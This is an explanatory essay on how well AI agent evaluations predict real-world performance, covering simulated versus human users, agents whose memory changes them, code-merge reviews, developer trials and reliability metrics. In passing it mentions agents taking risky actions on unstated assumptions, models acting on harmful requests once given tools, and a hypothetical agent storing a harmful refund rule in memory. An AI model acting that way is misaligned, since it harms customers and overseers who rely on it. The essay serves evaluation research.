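An evaluator can know exactly why an agent passed a test without knowing whether it would do the job elsewhere. That depends on how closely the test resembles real use and whether the agent stays the same.

### What a test environment has to reproduce

A realistic test for the airline's agent would need customers who forget their booking numbers, lose patience or change their minds. It would also need software agents, because some customers will send their own. Fares and web pages would have to change during a run, and a supervisor might interrupt halfway through. The agent would need the permissions it will have in real use, including ones it should rarely use. Its mistakes would also have to last, so that a booking it wrongly cancels on Monday is still cancelled when the customer calls again on Tuesday.

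Testers can build an environment in three ways, each with different costs:

| Environment | Realism | Repeatability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy, such as a mock database or saved web pages | Contains only what the designers included, and goes out of date | High, if testers restore it before every run | Expensive to build, cheap to reuse |
| Live system | Highest | Low, because sites and data change | Little to build, but mistakes can affect real people |
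| Environment simulated by a language model | Can cover almost any situation, but may respond as no real system would | Lower than a frozen copy, because responses vary | Cheap to build, with a model call for each response |

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits of testing agents in sandboxes and emulators. Sandboxes, which are isolated test environments, take a long time to build, so testers can't easily make one for every tool an agent might use. Emulators, which use a language model to simulate the tools, are less realistic and may miss some risks, such as those that arise only when many agents interact.

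Newer simulations are more detailed. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes SWE-DIVE, in which a simulated user responds to an agent's changes to a program, and Cowork-Gym, in which the simulated user can observe a persistent workspace. But an agent's score still depends partly on how helpful the designers make the feedback. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, GPT-5 did significantly better on one benchmark when the simulator gave it richer feedback.

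### Simulated customers and real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 people, who played the customers in all 165 tasks. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable one. The study tested 31 simulators, so the highest result is probably partly due to luck. The agent's better results with most of these models are stronger evidence of a difference between simulators and people than the 14-point gap.

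The simulators made the agent's job easier than people did. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns as a customer, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulators also tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, so the agent didn't have to ask for them. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators often politely tried another approach.

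More realistic simulators are hard to make. Zhou and colleagues rated simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely their behaviour, results and opinions of the agent matched people's. The best scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. In a small experiment, they used their findings to write a prompt meant to make GPT-5-mini more lifelike. Some of the model's behaviour moved closer to people's, but its overall rating fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

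A simulator that makes agents fail more often isn't necessarily more realistic. Agents succeeded less often with the four simulators that developers had specially trained to imitate users or sound human than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following their role. For example, one sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

Even a simulated user that seems human may be a poor tester. Researchers usually check simulated users of search systems by testing whether a classifier can tell them from real people. Zerhoudi (2026), in *SimEval-IR*, found that simulators that did well on this check were hardly any better at ranking search systems correctly (the correlation was 0.09). Matching how far down the results people click was a better predictor, with a correlation of magnitude 0.43, but that still accounts for less than a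 fifth of the variation. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) found something similar for agents. Several methods that imitated users' behaviour well did worse at reproducing who or what had caused real failures.

#### Which people?

Results also depend on which customers the simulator is supposed to represent. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with an agent built on GPT-4o. They sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer (0%, 20% and so on up to 100%), then calculated

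calibration error = Σᵢ wᵢ · |human success at level i − simulated success at level i|

where wᵢ is the share of people's conversations at level i. For US participants the error was 15.1 percentage points. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 31% of people, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39%.

The simulated rates average 50% across the six levels by design, and the overall rate with US participants was close, at 45.2%. Errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out, so the average hides most of the differences at individual levels.

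Some of the error also comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They ran each task only five times, and an agent with a 20% chance of success fails all five runs about a third of the time. Some tasks at the 0% level were therefore probably easier than they looked, and the agent would have succeeded more often if those tasks had been run again with the same simulator.

The agent succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model. A newer agent might treat speakers more equally, but a test with one standard simulated customer couldn't show whether it does. *Do Simulated Users Push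 Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites another study in which simulated customers understated the differences between real groups.

#### Checking a simulator against a few people

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. A tester could also use the smaller set to correct the simulated score. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of a large set of tasks with simulated users. On 100 of those tasks, it succeeds 72% of the time with simulated users and 60% with people. Subtracting the 12-point difference from 75% gives an estimate of 63% for the full set with people.

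Correcting the simulator's score with results from people works well only if the two usually give the same result on the same task. If their results differ on 40 of the 100 tasks, the correction has a standard error of about 6 points. The 60% score from people alone has a standard error of about 5 points, so the tester would do better to ignore the simulator. The tester would also need a new correction for each agent, since a more capable agent may cope better with impatient customers.

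People's opinions are also an imperfect standard. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that τ-bench's grader marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passes. The grader's verdict therefore barely indicated whether the customer was satisfied. Some of the disagreement must come from faults in τ-bench's tasks. But a customer can also be happy with a refund that the policy forbids, or not notice that the agent booked the wrong date.

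### Agents that change during use

Anwar and colleagues warned that agents may be "lifelong learners". A language model can change its behaviour in response to anything in its context, including feedback from people and its own notes. Many scaffolds also save information between tasks. The airline's agent could therefore behave differently on Friday than on Monday, even if nobody has changed the model.

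If M is the content of the agent's memory, its expected score is J(π, M). A test that starts every run with an empty memory measures only

J(π, empty)

while the score on Friday is J(π, M_Friday), which depends on every customer the agent has served that week. If testers clear the memory when they restore the environment between runs, they remove the very thing that makes the agent change.

Suppose the agent writes a harmful note to its memory in one conversation out of 500, such as "refunds are fine if the customer is upset". If it handles 200 conversations a day, there is an 80% chance that it has written at least one such note after four days. A test of 100 conversations has only an 18% chance of producing one, and if the tester clears the memory after each run, the note never affects another customer. Testers could instead run the test with a copy of the memory of an agent already in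 use, but this shows only how that agent behaves on that day.

*How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluations of agents that adapt to individual users need to report results for different users, because a single score can't show who gets worse service. It also describes methods for measuring how behaviour changes over long periods as largely unexplored.

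*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested a simpler kind of change. In its game, an agent crosses a grid to collect keys and reach a door, seeing only the squares around it. Some of what it sees is wrong, and the rules change every 25 steps. After 100 steps, the agent's abilities change, so its moves fail more often or looking around uses more energy. GPT-5.2 won 48% of games on the smallest grid and 26% on the largest. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest success rate on the smallest and largest grids but came third on the middle one.

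Each result comes from 50 games and has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could explain the changes in the models' ranking that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka interpret as instability. The experiment also provides less evidence about agents that change than its design suggests. Apart from Qwen3, which won only one game, the models took an average of 23 to 85 steps to win, so many of their wins came before their abilities changed. The game also doesn't test memory, which changes an agent according to what has happened to it, not on a schedule.

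#### Instructions that leave things out

Real users also give incomplete instructions, and Anwar and colleagues note that they seldom list everything an agent should leave alone. A customer who says "get me home on Saturday" probably doesn't want the agent to cancel the hotel, but may not think to mention it. Anwar and colleagues cite experiments in which agents filled such gaps with unjustified assumptions and took risky actions. An agent can ask questions or choose the most cautious action, but too many questions make it useless. A simulated customer who supplies every detail in the first message gives testers little chance to see whether the agent strikes this balance.

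### From passing tests to useful software

Software work provides some of the best evidence on how benchmark scores compare with real use. Whitfill and colleagues at METR (2026) had four people who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 code changes written by five models. The reviewers didn't know whether a change came from a person or a model. They also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them.

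METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% to adjust for the reviewers' strictness, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. Even so, the adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated test scores, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or broke other code, and some did not fix the original problem.

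The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human changes. The true approval rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, so the correct figure for the model with an adjusted score of 50% might be anywhere from 43% to 62%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. The review also covered only three projects, and only models released up to late 2025.

The test overstated how often the models' code was ready to use, but METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the work. An agent might quickly fix bad style if someone pointed it out, so a single review understates what a developer and an agent could produce together.

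#### Two trials with developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI tools were allowed. Tasks took 19% longer when the tools were allowed, although the developers had expected them to cut their time by 24% and still believed afterwards that the tools had cut it by 20%.

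The trial tested people using tools, mostly a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so it doesn't measure how well an agent works alone. The result may not apply to beginners or unfamiliar projects either. At the time, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The trial does show that a model's benchmark score and its users' impressions can both be poor guides to how much time it saves.

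METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks now took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable because the developers who liked AI most were reluctant to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for two of them and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the other eight, the trial will show no saving, even though AI would save 10% of the time across all ten. METR thinks developers were probably saving more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards the trial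 as very weak evidence of how much.

Asking people directly avoids this problem, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would cut the time for a task by 67%, far more than either group saved in the trial. Some of the difference may be real, since the survey asked different people at a later date, but developers in the first trial had misjudged even whether AI was making them faster or slower.

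### Reliability as well as accuracy

An agent may also fail in use because people need more from it than a good average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four requirements from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measure them with twelve metrics:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
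- Robustness is how much of its accuracy it keeps when a tool fails, a date format changes or a user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks a rule and how much harm follows.

The metric for consistent results is

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where p̂ₜ is the agent's success rate on task t, and T is the number of tasks. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one that has a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04. (With only five runs per task, the second agent would score about 0.23 on average, because small samples make an agent look more consistent.)

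Consistency partly depends on accuracy, so readers need both figures. An agent that fails every time scores 1 for consistency, the same as one that always succeeds. An agent whose success rate rises from 95% to 99% on every task raises its consistency score from 0.81 to 0.96 with no other change.

The safety score is

1 − P(violation) × average severity

with severity set at 0.25 for minor violations, 0.5 for medium ones and 1 for serious ones. An agent that causes serious harm in 1% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that breaks a minor rule in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of the overall reliability score, so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare disasters.

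In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. This is one reason higher benchmark scores may not make an agent ready to work alone.

Ordinary benchmarks are far too small to establish the levels of safety that engineers require in other fields. One industrial standard that Rabanser and colleagues cite requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that an agent meets this limit, a tester would need about 300,000 runs without a dangerous failure.

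### Could an agent test still be the better guide?

Despite this evidence of a gap, agent tests can be a better guide to real performance than exams, even if their results vary more. Repairing a real program, as some agent tests require, is much closer to a programmer's job than answering a multiple-choice question about programming.

The total error of a forecast has two parts:

(typical error)² = (transfer error)² + (sampling error)²

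Transfer error is the difference between true performance on the test and performance in real use. Suppose an exam has a transfer error of 20 points and a sampling error of 0.5, and an agent test has a transfer error of 8 and a sampling error of 5. The exam score will typically differ from real-use performance by about 20 points, and the agent test score by about 9. More runs and tasks can reduce the agent test's sampling error, but adding exam questions of the same kind can't make the exam more like real use.

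Safety research suggests that realistic test conditions matter, since models that had refused harmful requests in chat acted on the same requests when tested with tools. A developer trial by Becker and colleagues suggests that realistic tasks matter too. They cite two earlier experiments in which AI made people 21% and 56% faster at artificial coding tasks. In their own trial, developers working on real tasks were slower with AI, although the developers and tools also differed from those in the earlier experiments.

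The merge study gives more mixed support. A model that passes SWE-bench's tests has at least changed a real program, and METR accepts that such benchmarks are useful for comparing models. In the study, 61 of GPT-5's changes passed the tests, as did 60 of Claude Opus 4's and 63 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which makes the three look almost equal. However, the reviewers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse. The realistic tasks didn't reveal this difference because the tests didn't measure code quality, which mattered to the people who would use the code.

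Agent tests can also introduce transfer errors that exams don't have, such as those caused by overly helpful simulated customers. AgentVQA showed that a static test can sometimes rank models almost the same way as an interactive one. To learn which kind of test better predicts success in a real job, researchers would need to give the same models an exam, an agent test and the job itself. None of the studies described here did this. The case for agent tests is strongest when the tasks, tools and grader all come from the work in question, and weak when the test resembles that work only in letting the model take actions.

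### Trying agents in the open and monitoring them after release

Chen and colleagues suggest experimenting with open-world evaluations and drawing more on data from real use, because prepared environments leave so much out. An open-world evaluation gives an agent a task outside any prepared environment, such as setting up a working online shop. It can show that an agent can do something at all and expose obstacles no benchmark designer thought of, such as a payment company that asks for a phone call.

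A live test run only once or a few times can't show how often the agent would succeed. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, and three out of three with 29% to 100%. Other researchers can't repeat the test exactly, because the world will have changed. If people helped the agent past an obstacle, the evaluators also have to decide how much of the success to credit to the agent. Live access also carries the risks that UK AISI's incidents exposed.

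Monitoring an agent after release covers many more runs than testing does beforehand. An airline that handles 10,000 conversations a day collects 300,000 in a month, enough to find failures that occur once in many thousands of runs. Monitoring can also show when an agent's behaviour changes over time. But failures can still go undetected, for example when a customer doesn't complain about a missed refund because they never learn about it.

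Users also choose which tasks to give an agent. If they give a new agent harder tasks because they trust it more, its success rate may fall even though it has improved. Records of use don't show what would have happened without the agent. Epoch AI ran into this problem when it used language models to estimate how long engineers would have needed to do the same work without AI. Such estimates exaggerate the benefit, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

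An airline can solve part of this problem by randomly assigning customers to the old or new version of its agent. Suppose the old version gives mistaken refunds in 0.5% of conversations and the airline wants to detect a rise to 1%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, it needs about 4,700 conversations with each version. A busy airline could collect those from real customers in a day. If the new version's error rate is 1%, about 47 of its customers will receive a wrong refund before the airline finds out.
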